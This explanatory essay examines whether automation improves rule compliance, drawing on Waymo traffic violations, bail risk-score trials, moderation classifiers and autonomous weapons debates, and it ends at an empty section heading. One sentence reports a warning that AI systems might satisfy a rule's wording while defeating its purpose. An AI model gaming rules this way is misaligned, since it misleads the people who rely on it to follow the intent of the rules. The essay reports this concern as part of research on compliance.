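# Does Automation Improve Rule Compliance Once Systems Are Fielded?

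## What it means to say that automation improves compliance

Developers, officials and scholars often argue that automated systems will follow rules better than people do, or will make people follow them better. They have argued this about self-driving cars, the risk scores judges consult at bail hearings, the filters social media companies run over posts, and software that helps armed forces choose targets. Legal scholars now discuss it for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. Once a system is fielded, meaning put into ordinary use outside the developer's tests, the argument is a factual claim that anyone with good enough records can check.

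In May 2023, for example, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used the sensors on its driverless cars to record how fast other vehicles travelled in San Francisco and Phoenix. *Past the limit* (2023) reports that human drivers exceeded the speed limit between 27% and 47% of the time, depending on the road, and drove more than 5 mph over it between 7% and 21% of the time. Waymo said that its own car "is designed to follow applicable speed limits" and so would make the streets safer. It was therefore comparing measured human driving with how its car is intended to drive.

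### Whose violations count

The claim can mean at least three things. It can mean that the machine breaks fewer rules than a human would in its place, or that a person breaks fewer rules with the machine than without it. The most demanding reading is that fewer violations occur in total, whoever commits them.

A robotaxi that never speeds satisfies the machine reading. But if its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus, their switch to a robotaxi does not itself reduce speeding in the city. Speeding might still fall, because a car that keeps to the limit holds up the traffic behind it. When Campolettano et al. (2025) estimated human speeds from robotaxi sensors, they used only vehicles travelling in the opposite direction, to limit the robotaxi's influence on the speeds they recorded. This gives a clearer picture of how people drive on their own, but it leaves out an effect that a measure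 of total speeding should include.

Which reading makes sense depends on what the system does. Some systems advise a person who makes the decision. A risk score estimates the chance that a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest, and a judge decides how to respond. A targeting aid proposes a target, and a commander decides whether to strike. Only the judge can violate bail law, so the score affects compliance with it only through the judge's decisions. The person receiving the advice may override it, rightly or wrongly. They may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and so adopt the system's errors. With risk scores, "compliance" sometimes refers to the defendant's conduct after release and sometimes to the judge's adherence to the statute, and one can improve without the other.

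When automation enforces a rule, as moderation filters, speed limiters and speed cameras do, the claim that it improves compliance means that the people subject to the rule, such as posters and drivers, break it less often. A limiter makes speeding nearly impossible, a camera only makes drivers liable to a fine, and a filter may act after the user has posted. A platform may therefore remove more banned posts without users writing fewer of them.

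Self-driving cars and AI agents take actions themselves, so the issue is whether the machine's own conduct complies. *Superintelligence and Law*, a 2026 paper on AI and the legal order, argues that whatever their legal status, agents taking consequential actions "will behaviorally either comply with or violate law". O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe a corresponding design goal of building agents that refuse illegal orders and refuse to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. They also note that an evaluator might test a model alone, a model built into a larger system, or a person with access to either.

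On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A test of the driving software alone might have scored the initial stop as a success, but the system Waymo had fielded, which included the assistant, broke Texas law.

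Whether automation increases compliance is also a separate question from whether more compliance is desirable. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that AI systems might learn to satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, and O'Keefe and colleagues observe that people chafe at perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws.

### Rates, totals and records

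The compliance rate is the share of occasions on which a rule applied and the actor kept it. The violation rate is the remainder. Exposure is the number of occasions on which someone could have broken the rule, such as miles driven, posts made, cases decided or strikes flown. Multiplying gives the total:

total violations = exposure × violation rate

Nobody observes that total directly. What reaches a court file, a regulator or a company dashboard depends on the detection rate, the share of actual violations that somebody notices and records:

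recorded violations = total violations × detection rate

Suppose people perform a task 10,000 times a year and break a rule on 4% of occasions. A new tool halves the violation rate but also makes the task cheaper, so the number of occasions triples. Suppose also that fewer people now watch each occasion.

| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Violation rate | 4% | 2% |
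| Total violations | 400 | 600 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 25% |
| Recorded violations | 200 | 150 |

The violation rate has halved (the compliance rate has gone from 96% to 98%), but total violations have risen by half, and violations in the official record have fallen by a quarter. The tripling of use is a usage shift, a change in how often or where people do a task, or in who does it, after a system arrives. When a tool halves the violation rate, total violations rise only if use more than doubles.

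The example assumes that none of the extra 20,000 occasions would have occurred without the tool. If a quarter of them would have occurred anyway, at the old 4% violation rate, there would also be 600 violations without the tool (400, plus 4% of 5,000). If more than a quarter would have, the tool reduces the total. So it matters a good deal whether a robotaxi trip replaces a human-driven trip or is an additional trip.

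Real records rarely include every figure needed to measure compliance. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that San Francisco gave Waymo 4,178 parking tickets in 2025 and 4,131 between January and 17 July 2026. The daily rate rose by roughly 80%. Without the number of pick-ups in each period, we can't tell whether the cars were more likely to park illegally at each stop or simply stopped more often.

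The school-bus violations raise the same problem, with higher stakes. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Cars that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again before the bus had turned off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo had updated the software on 17 November and believed its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations. A year later NHTSA opened a query into the remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

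That rules out a complete fix, but the violation rate may still have fallen. Robotaxis probably met many more school buses in the year after the update than in the few months of reports before it, and officials may have caught a larger share of the failures because two federal agencies were watching. Testing Waymo's belief would require counting the stopped school buses that its cars met and those that human drivers met on the same routes, since miles driven would be a poor substitute for these counts.

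The comparator is the people or older system whose conduct the automated system is compared with, in this case human drivers. The choice of comparator can decide the result, because an average driver, a sober professional and last year's software are three different standards. The automated system needs to be defined just as carefully. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve AI models under identical conditions and found compliance rates as much as 46 percentage points apart, so "AI agents" is too broad a category to compare with people.

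Detection can also differ between human drivers and automated systems. Until 2026, California police had no procedure for issuing a notice to a driverless car that broke a traffic rule. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned of cars stalled in traffic only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Officers can now issue a "notice of noncompliance", but the manufacturer must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, and the police need not send a copy. A comparison of tickets per mile from before the change would have favored driverless cars regardless of how they drove.

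New York's speed cameras show how detection can change while an enforcement system is in use. The average fixed site produced 123 notices a day in 2014 and fewer than 10 in 2022, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* (2024). Over the same years, a growing number of speeding cars passed the cameras with missing, temporary or covered plates. In the first half of 2023, the contractor rejected more than a million events for such reasons, which the Comptroller put at 22% of all events the cameras recorded. Some of these rejections involved no evasion, as when another vehicle blocked the view, but drivers who tape over a digit are responding to speed enforcement by breaking another rule.

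This is displacement, a fall in one kind of violation matched by a rise in another that the system does not check. Government evaluators use the word for an improvement in one place that makes another place worse. Displacement cannot account for the whole decline in New York. The contractor rejected 36.6% of camera events in 2022, and adding them all back would raise the daily figure to about 16 per site, still far below 123. A change in the mix of sites could explain some of the rest, since the city went from 20 camera zones to 750 and had to give priority to streets with bad speed or crash records.

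### Crashes, rearrests and civilian deaths

Because violations are hard to count, researchers often measure a proxy outcome instead. This is usually crashes for cars, rearrests for risk scores, and civilian deaths for targeting aids. People may well care more about these outcomes than about the violations, but they are unreliable evidence of compliance because a lawful act can cause harm and an unlawful one can cause none.

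Six vehicles, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, passed the school bus in Austin that January morning. No crash followed, so a crash study would not record the event. Conversely, a car that brakes lawfully for a pedestrian can still be hit from behind by an inattentive driver, so a crash count alone does not show who broke a rule. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to California between 2018 and 2022, according to a study that the California State Assembly cites.

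Rearrest records what the police did, so it measures reoffending imperfectly. People offend without getting caught, police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing, and both happen more in some neighbourhoods than in others. Rearrest is an even worse measure of the judge's compliance, because a judge who lawfully releases a defendant has broken no rule if the defendant later offends.

In war the gap is wider. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (2006), declining to open an investigation into the conduct of forces in Iraq, explained that the death of civilians in an armed conflict "does not in itself constitute a war crime". A crime requires an intentional attack on civilians, or an attack launched in the knowledge that the incidental harm would be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The prosecutor had estimates of several thousand civilian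 casualties between March and May 2003, and found no reasonable basis to believe that a clearly excessive attack within the court's jurisdiction had taken place. That finding covers only a small part of the air campaign, because states outside the court's jurisdiction flew about 95% of the sorties. The legal test depends on what the attacker knew and expected, which a count of deaths does not record.

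### What would have happened without the system

Even a perfect count of violations would not show whether automation caused any improvement in compliance. To say that it did is to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if nobody had fielded the system. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)* ranks study designs largely by how well they approximate the counterfactual. A good approximation is subject to all the same influences except the system itself. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the British government's evaluation manual, lists the influences that usually distort the comparison: broader trends, coincidence, other interventions and selection bias.

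Any of these can be a confound, something other than the automation that changed with it and could explain the result. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared Nissan Rogues with partial automation, which helps with steering and speed while the driver supervises, to Rogues with automatic emergency braking alone. The cars with partial automation had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile on limited-access roads, but 43% fewer on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom switch the system on. Partial automation is therefore unlikely to explain the difference on the slower roads. The equipped cars generally had better headlights, and their buyers may have differed too.

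A change in usage needs different handling. If the system caused people to drive more or launch strikes more often, any violations resulting from that extra use are part of its effect on total violations. An analyst who adjusts for the extra use measures only the system's effect on the violation rate.

Several kinds of study try to supply the missing comparison, or manage without it:

- A randomised trial allots the system by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in whether they have it.
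- A natural experiment relies on a law, date or cut-off that the researcher did not set, such as the Kentucky law that made judges consult a risk score before setting bail.
- Difference-in-differences, a common way of analysing natural experiments, compares the change over time in a group that received the system with the change in a group that did not.
- Regression discontinuity compares cases just above a cut-off score with cases just below it.
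- A matched comparison pairs users with non-users who resemble them in known respects, and stays exposed to the unknown ones.
- A before-and-after study has no comparison group, and attributes to the system whatever else changed in the meantime.
- Usage records show how often people follow, override or switch off a system, which helps to explain an effect but does not establish one.
- Operators' own figures and outside investigations, such as those into US strikes in Somalia, count violations or harms, often without the exposure needed to turn them into rates.
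- A controlled test puts an AI agent in an invented task where breaking a rule pays, so the researcher knows the exposure exactly and can inspect every action, but has to guess how far the results carry over to ordinary use.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* asks evaluators to describe the comparison group clearly, whichever method they choose. For fielded systems, that often means reconstructing how people behaved before measurement began.

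## Predictions made before the systems were fielded

Many claims about automation and compliance began as forecasts, made before anyone had field data. A roboticist predicted that machines would fight more lawfully than soldiers, and economists simulated bail decisions made by an algorithm. Road safety researchers estimated how many crashes driver assistance could prevent, and technology executives told legislators that software would find banned posts. All of these forecasts started from real human failings, but the forecasters knew a good deal about the bail algorithm and very little about the machines that would fight wars.

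### Robots that obey the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, predicted in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that military robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and so spare civilians. He did not expect them to obey those laws perfectly.

Arkin argued that a soldier who can't tell whether someone is armed may shoot first to stay alive, whereas a robot is expendable and can hold its fire until it has identified the target. It can also be built without the fear and anger that push people toward crimes. He expected robots to have better sensors, such as radar that penetrates walls, and to combine information from many sources faster than a person could. They could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to what one already believes. A robot serving alongside soldiers could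 report their violations, and its presence might deter some.

Arkin based the human side of the comparison on a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants, which fits the argument about emotion.

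The survey shows that troops fell short, but it does not give a violation rate, because someone who kicked a civilian once counts the same as someone who did it every week. It defined "mistreating" as hitting or kicking people or needlessly damaging property, which leaves out unlawful killing, the violation that matters most for an armed robot. Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes also includes unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count, which come from commanders and could reach a robot through its instructions. *War criminality* (2022), by Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, objects on related grounds that most harm to civilians comes from accumulated collateral damage, so removing soldiers' emotions would leave most of it in place.

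Arkin conceded that the machine did not yet exist, and the laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation. The unsolved problems included telling combatants from civilians and turning treaties into rules a computer could apply. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin called the goal attainable "but not soon and not easily", limited it to narrow situations with robots working alongside soldiers, and supported a moratorium. *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020) held that robots should be released only if they outperform soldiers on noncombatant casualties, and banned if they do not. Casualties are easier to measure than obedience to the law, but they are a proxy for it.

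In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, gave the argument a new basis in psychology. He maintains that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. Critics often give the example of children playing with toy guns, whom a human would supposedly recognise as harmless. In Heller's version, the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die, and the children are fifteen-year-old boys, so a fatal mistake looks likely.

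The evidence Heller cites comes largely from experiments. In one series, police officers had to decide quickly whether to shoot men holding guns or household objects. They mistakenly shot Black men far more often than white men. Race did not affect their ability to tell who was armed, but they needed less certainty before shooting Black men. In another study, naval air-defence officers assessed incoming aircraft in six simulated scenarios, and the experienced officers showed the same biases as the trainees. Heller infers that better training won't fix the problem. People who program and activate a weapon work before the fighting, in calmer conditions, and should therefore make fewer such errors.

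Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) identified a drawback of deciding early. An attack is proportionate if the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and that depends on conditions at the moment of the attack. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon must rely on its makers' predictions about how it will behave in situations they may not have foreseen. Deciding earlier therefore reduces errors made under stress but adds errors made without current information, and nobody has shown which are more common.

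The main reply to Arkin and Heller is that they compare a hypothetical machine with actual people. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, pointed out that Arkin's software had no cameras or other sensors and no means of telling a combatant from a civilian. It relied on information from systems that others had yet to develop. A machine given correct information about every target will easily outperform a tired soldier, but this comparison leaves out telling combatants from civilians, which is the hardest part of the soldier's job.

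Some of Sharkey's technical forecasting now looks too pessimistic. Sharkey thought limited visual discrimination in narrowly constrained circumstances might come within fifty years. Russell (2022), an AI researcher who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, recalls that the software on self-driving cars could already track people in video by 2015. The complaint about missing evidence has held up better, and Heller largely accepts it. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, write that systematic comparison of autonomous weapons and soldiers is "completely absent" from the debate. They propose listing the mental tasks each legal rule requires, then assessing how well machines and soldiers perform each task now and might later. To spare a civilian truck, for instance, an attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it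 carries building supplies and not ammunition.

Their data on people also need careful interpretation. They cite friendly fire's 24% share of American casualties in Operation Desert Storm as evidence that soldiers misidentify targets. But that share also depends on how many Americans the enemy hit. If Iraqi forces had fought more effectively, the share would have fallen even if American soldiers had made just as many mistakes.

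Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, rejects actual soldiers as the standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse this by saying that others kill three. On this view the law demands perfect respect for civilians, and beating a poor average does not make a weapon acceptable. This argument is about what armed forces may do, so it doesn't contradict Arkin's prediction. Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might prove more reliable than people against ships, tanks and aircraft in a confined area. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), an answer to critics, Heller describes the case for these weapons as consequentialist and therefore empirical, but nobody had made the comparison it depends on.

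### Simulated bail decisions

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used a working algorithm and records of real cases, neither of which Arkin had. The records covered about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had decided whether to release an arrested person before trial. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court, so the researchers trained the algorithm to predict that failure from the current charge, the past record and the defendant's age.

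The algorithm could learn only from released defendants, because someone in jail has no chance to miss court. This makes it hard to say how the algorithm would have done in the judge's place. If it would have released someone the judge detained, nobody knows whether that person would have come to court. It is risky to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same file, because the judge may have noticed something that the file omits, such as the defendant's manner in the courtroom.

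The researchers solved part of the problem by using differences in leniency between judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers start with the 90 released by the lenient judges, whose outcomes are known, and let the algorithm detain the ten it rates riskiest. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 released by the strict judges. Both groups come from similar sets of 100 defendants, and the researchers don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released. In the actual data, the algorithm chose whom to detain better than the strict judges did.

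This method can only add detentions to those a lenient judge has already made. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to infer detained defendants' outcomes from those of similar released defendants. They then checked how much the gains would shrink if the detained defendants were riskier than those released. In this simulation, which produced their best-known figures, the algorithm could reduce "crime" by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate, reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, or achieve smaller reductions in both.

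"Crime" in those figures means failure to appear in court, so the forecast concerns defendants' compliance. It doesn't show that judges would follow bail law more closely, although a judge who ranked defendants more accurately by flight risk would arguably be doing what the New York statute required. The forecast also assumes that the algorithm makes the decision. In practice judges receive a score and may override it, and later natural experiments measured how they respond.

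This is still much stronger evidence than Arkin had. The researchers tested the algorithm on the same kinds of cases that the judges decided, and they could count the failures for both. It was still uncertain whether a court that used the algorithm would get the simulated result.

### Crashes that driver assistance could prevent

Forecasts for driver assistance usually begin with police crash records. An analyst counts the crashes of a type that a feature could address, such as rear-end collisions for a system that warns of a car ahead. The analyst then reduces the count to allow for cars without the feature, drivers who turn it off, and occasions when it fails:

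crashes avoided = relevant crashes × share of cars fitted × share of driving with it on × effectiveness when on

Jermakian (2011), in *Crash avoidance potential of four passenger vehicle technologies*, made the first count of crashes these features might prevent, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. Forward collision warning was relevant to as many as 1,165,000 US crashes a year, of which 879 were fatal. Lane departure warning was relevant to far fewer crashes, 179,000, but 7,529 of those were fatal. These are upper limits. A feature would prevent that many crashes only if every car had it and it always worked.

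The later terms can make such a number much smaller. If half of all cars had forward collision warning, drivers left it on for 80% of their driving, and it prevented 40% of the relevant crashes, it would avert about 186,000 crashes a year, 16% of the upper limit. (The three rates are invented for illustration.) Multiplying averages like this also assumes that the drivers who buy the feature and leave it on face the same risks as everyone else, but careful drivers may be the most likely to use it and may already have a lower risk of these crashes.

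The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies in an Uncertain Future* (2023) projected that driver assistance would prevent about 37 million US crashes between 2021 and 2050, or 16% of those that would otherwise occur. The projection accounted for the spread of the technology and its limited use. By 2023, researchers had measured crash effects for some features, so they no longer had to assume every part of the formula.

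These forecasts don't cover traffic violations. Automatic braking may save a driver who follows too closely, but the driver may keep doing it. The link between preventing crashes and following rules is clearer for self-driving cars. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, sorted more than 5,000 crashes by the driver's error. Only about a third resulted solely from failures of perception or from incapacity, such as drunkenness or falling asleep, so a car that only saw better and never became incapacitated would prevent roughly that third. Around 40% of the crashes involved planning or deciding errors, including speeding and illegal manoeuvres. To prevent those, manufacturers have to program the car to follow the rules even when the passenger is in a hurry.

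### Software that finds banned posts

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Senate that AI tools would be able to handle the linguistic nuances of hate speech within five to ten years. "Today, we're just not there on that," he added. He was more confident about terrorism. Of the Islamic State and Al Qaeda content that Facebook removed, he said, its systems flagged 99% before any person saw it. Susan Wojcicki, then head of YouTube, had written in December 2017 that machine learning flagged 98% of the violent extremist videos YouTube removed, and that the company had begun training it on hate speech and child safety.

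The reasoning was that people can't read billions of posts but software can, and that software already worked for some kinds of content. The percentages are weaker support than they look because they are shares of the content the company removed, which excludes posts that nobody found.

Developers test a moderation classifier, the software that sorts posts into allowed and banned, on posts that people have already labelled. Its accuracy is the share of these posts on which its output matches the label. If half the test posts break the rules, and the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, its accuracy is 95%. On a million ordinary posts, of which 1,000 break the rules, the same classifier would catch 950 but also flag 49,950 allowed posts, so about 98% of its flags would be wrong. The platform can reduce wrong flags by requiring more certainty before it acts, but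 it will then miss more of the banned posts.

The labels may also be wrong or disputed. A test set of last year's posts won't contain the spellings that users invent this year to get past the filter. Zuckerberg's forecast was about detection, so it could come true even if users post as much banned material as before.

### What the forecasts took for granted

All four forecasts depend on someone acting on the machine's output. Kleinberg and colleagues treated the algorithm's ranking as the decision, and a platform gains nothing from a correct flag if a reviewer wrongly dismisses it. Crash forecasters do account for this, with a separate term for use in their formula. Even when robots fire on their own, a commander decides where to send them, and many military systems only advise. Heller reviews research showing that automation bias grows as a machine becomes more reliable. Operators can also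 trust a machine too little. Before the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew ignored information from the ship's own combat system that the aircraft was climbing, not descending. Arkin cites the same disaster as a case of scenario fulfillment, in which people interpret new information to fit what they already believe.

The forecasters also assumed that the machine would meet the same mix of cases as the people it was compared with. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) identifies this assumption in Arkin's argument and compares it to assuming that armies would use cruise missiles only where they had once used spears. Defenders of autonomous weapons often say that armed forces could confine them to deserts or the open sea, where there are few civilians. Human Rights Watch replies that supporters of cluster munitions used to give the same kind of example,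 a lone military target in an empty desert, before armies fired the munitions into populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This one precedent doesn't show that every weapon will spread in this way, but it is a good reason to doubt a compliance rate estimated only for the easy cases. A milder version of the problem arises with bail, where an algorithm trained on arrests from 2008 to 2013 may do worse once the police change whom they arrest.

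The total number of violations depends just as much on how often the systems are used. According to Russell, the claim that autonomous weapons will protect civilians implies that armed forces will use them much as they use drones. If armed forces use them more often, or if other groups acquire them, civilian casualties could be far greater even with more accurate targeting. He expects the weapons to become cheap, and a single shipping container could hold a million of them, since they need no individual supervision. He doesn't estimate how much use would grow. Heller thinks the weapons will improve compliance with the law, but he finds the most persuasive objection to be that they make it easier for democratic states to go to war by reducing casualties. Similarly, driver assistance might lead people to drive more, and a court that trusted its risk score might use it on more people.

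Finally, someone has to write the rule in a form that a machine can apply. This is easy for a speed limit but much harder for the duty to spare civilians. Sharkey notes that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Heller answers that recognising combatants mostly means recognising objects, and that where the law really is vague, as with proportionality, soldiers also struggle to apply it. Even if Heller is right, a vague rule makes it hard to tell whether soldiers or machines comply more often. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting a recorded event, a missed court date. Platforms rely on their reviewers' labels.

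Arkin later addressed testing directly. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which he wrote with Wagner and colleagues, proposes "autonomous readiness levels" that commanders would use to judge, before fielding a weapon, whether it is fit for a given use. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work, and two of the four authors are at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Evaluators score the weapon on each of the Defense Department's five principles for responsible AI. On responsibility, for example, 0 means the proposed use is illegal and 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers are percentage improvements over that minimum. Evaluators can add letters for conduct beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately trying to reduce civilian harm.

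Evaluators would score a weapon by rating how difficult a mission is and how capable the weapon's design is, then running many simulated variants of the mission and recording what the weapon does. In one example, a drone is allowed to attack enemy vehicles inside a designated zone and finds a convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The knowledge graph that links this evidence to the score was still under development.

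This test would improve on arguing from the failings of soldiers, because a weapon could fail it. Generating many variants of a mission also addresses part of the worry about the mix of cases, at least for situations the designers think of. But the baseline is a lawyer's minimum, and Arkin originally claimed that robots would do better than soldiers. Testing that claim would mean putting soldiers through the same simulated missions and scoring them the same way. Evaluators would also assign the level for a particular kind of mission, so the method doesn't account for how many missions armed forces will fly once the weapon is cheap.

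## Randomised trials in courts, online communities and cars

Random assignment avoids the problem with the Nissan comparison, in which buyers of better-equipped cars may have driven differently anyway. If a coin toss decides who gets a system, the two groups end up similar in how careful their members are and in every other trait, including those nobody recorded. Chance can still leave the groups slightly different, but statisticians can calculate how large the difference is likely to be.

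Randomising leaves other problems. A result from one court may not hold in another. Most trials last weeks or months, and people may take longer than that to trust a system or find ways around it. They may also behave better because they know researchers are watching. The system can also affect the control group. A judge who sees risk scores in half of all cases may start to give weight to the same factors in the other half, which would make the scores look less influential than they are. A trial of a bail score also can't show whether the police would arrest more people once the court relied on the score.

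A trial normally measures the average effect of supplying a system across everyone who receives it, including those who ignore it. This suits a question about fielded systems, which people can often ignore too.

### A risk score in Dane County

In 2017 Dane County, Wisconsin, decided to try the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score for people awaiting trial. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, the risk that they will miss court and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The judge can either release the defendant on a "signature bond", a signed promise to return, or demand cash bail.

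In the trial that Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a court clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting record only if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

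The county assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge granted a signature bond to 705 of the 943 defendants without a printout (about 75%) and to 705 of the 948 with one (about 74%).

Although the totals were similar, the printout changed who got which decision in some cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, which were available for every case whether or not the judge saw them. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. More of the defendants marked for bail had to pay it, and more of those marked for release got a signature bond, so the total barely changed. An override rate is also hard to interpret alone. With the printout,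 the judge departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases, but in most of the others the judge would have made the recommended decision even without seeing it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues faced the same gap in the data as Kleinberg and colleagues when they tested whether the decisions had improved. When a judge demands bail, nobody sees what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment partly solves this problem because it makes the share of defendants who would offend on a signature bond about the same in both groups. Researchers can count the defendants who got a signature bond and then offended. If one group has fewer of them, the judge must have demanded bail from more of the defendants in that group who would have offended. Similarly, if more defendants in one group got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, fewer in that group faced needless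 bail. Adding the two differences gives the change in the judge's error rate, although the error rate itself remains unknown.

Imai and colleagues' counts illustrate the calculation. Without the printout, 22.4% of all defendants got a signature bond and then committed a new crime, compared with 21.3% with it. The share who got a signature bond and committed no new crime was 52.4% without the printout and 53.1% with it. The error rate was therefore about 1.7 percentage points lower with the PSA, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data, also found no significant improvement, and they did not find that the judge was overriding correct recommendations.

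They then estimated how the PSA would have done by itself. The trial had no group in which the PSA decided, so they could only calculate upper and lower limits for its error rate. Even so, the PSA alone would clearly have led to needless bail more often than the judge's decisions did. It recommended bail in 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in 25%. In the published version, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was the better choice if needless bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that led to a new crime. At lower values the data didn't show which was better, and the PSA wasn't shown to be better at any value. Llama 3, a language model much weaker than today's, was also harsher than the judge when given only the facts that the PSA uses.

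Part of the PSA's poor result may come from where Dane County set the line between bail and release. A formula that recommends bail far more often than the judge will tend to produce more needless bail, even if it ranks defendants well. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem in the New York simulation, where an algorithm chose better than judges, by comparing the two at equal rates of detention or of missed court dates.

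The ranking also seems to have been weak. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the final results, after two years of follow-up, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Commissioners, the court officers who run these hearings, moved modestly toward the PSA's recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Yet 28% of defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime, against 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates, violent crime and days in jail didn't change significantly either.

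Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. First, defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores, so the PSA gave commissioners little useful information. Second, bail seems to have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail. If that is right, even bail decisions based on a perfect score could have prevented few violations.

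All these outcomes measure what defendants did, so they provide little evidence about whether the PSA made judges follow bail law more closely. That law required judges to consider the risks of missed court dates and new crime along with other factors, such as ties to the community.

The results also have limitations. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the first analysis covered a single judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues had to assume that a printout in one case did not influence the judge's later decisions. They used only each defendant's first case to make this more plausible, but a judge could still learn how the formula works. Prosecutors and defence lawyers could also see the PSA, so some of its influence may have come through their arguments.

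Trials elsewhere can reduce the reliance on one site. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a similar trial of the PSA in Utah, where judges make the first decision from a file, with no live hearing. The score may influence decisions more there because the judge has less other information. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In Dane County, a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report on the county's own trial.

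### Warnings before a post goes up

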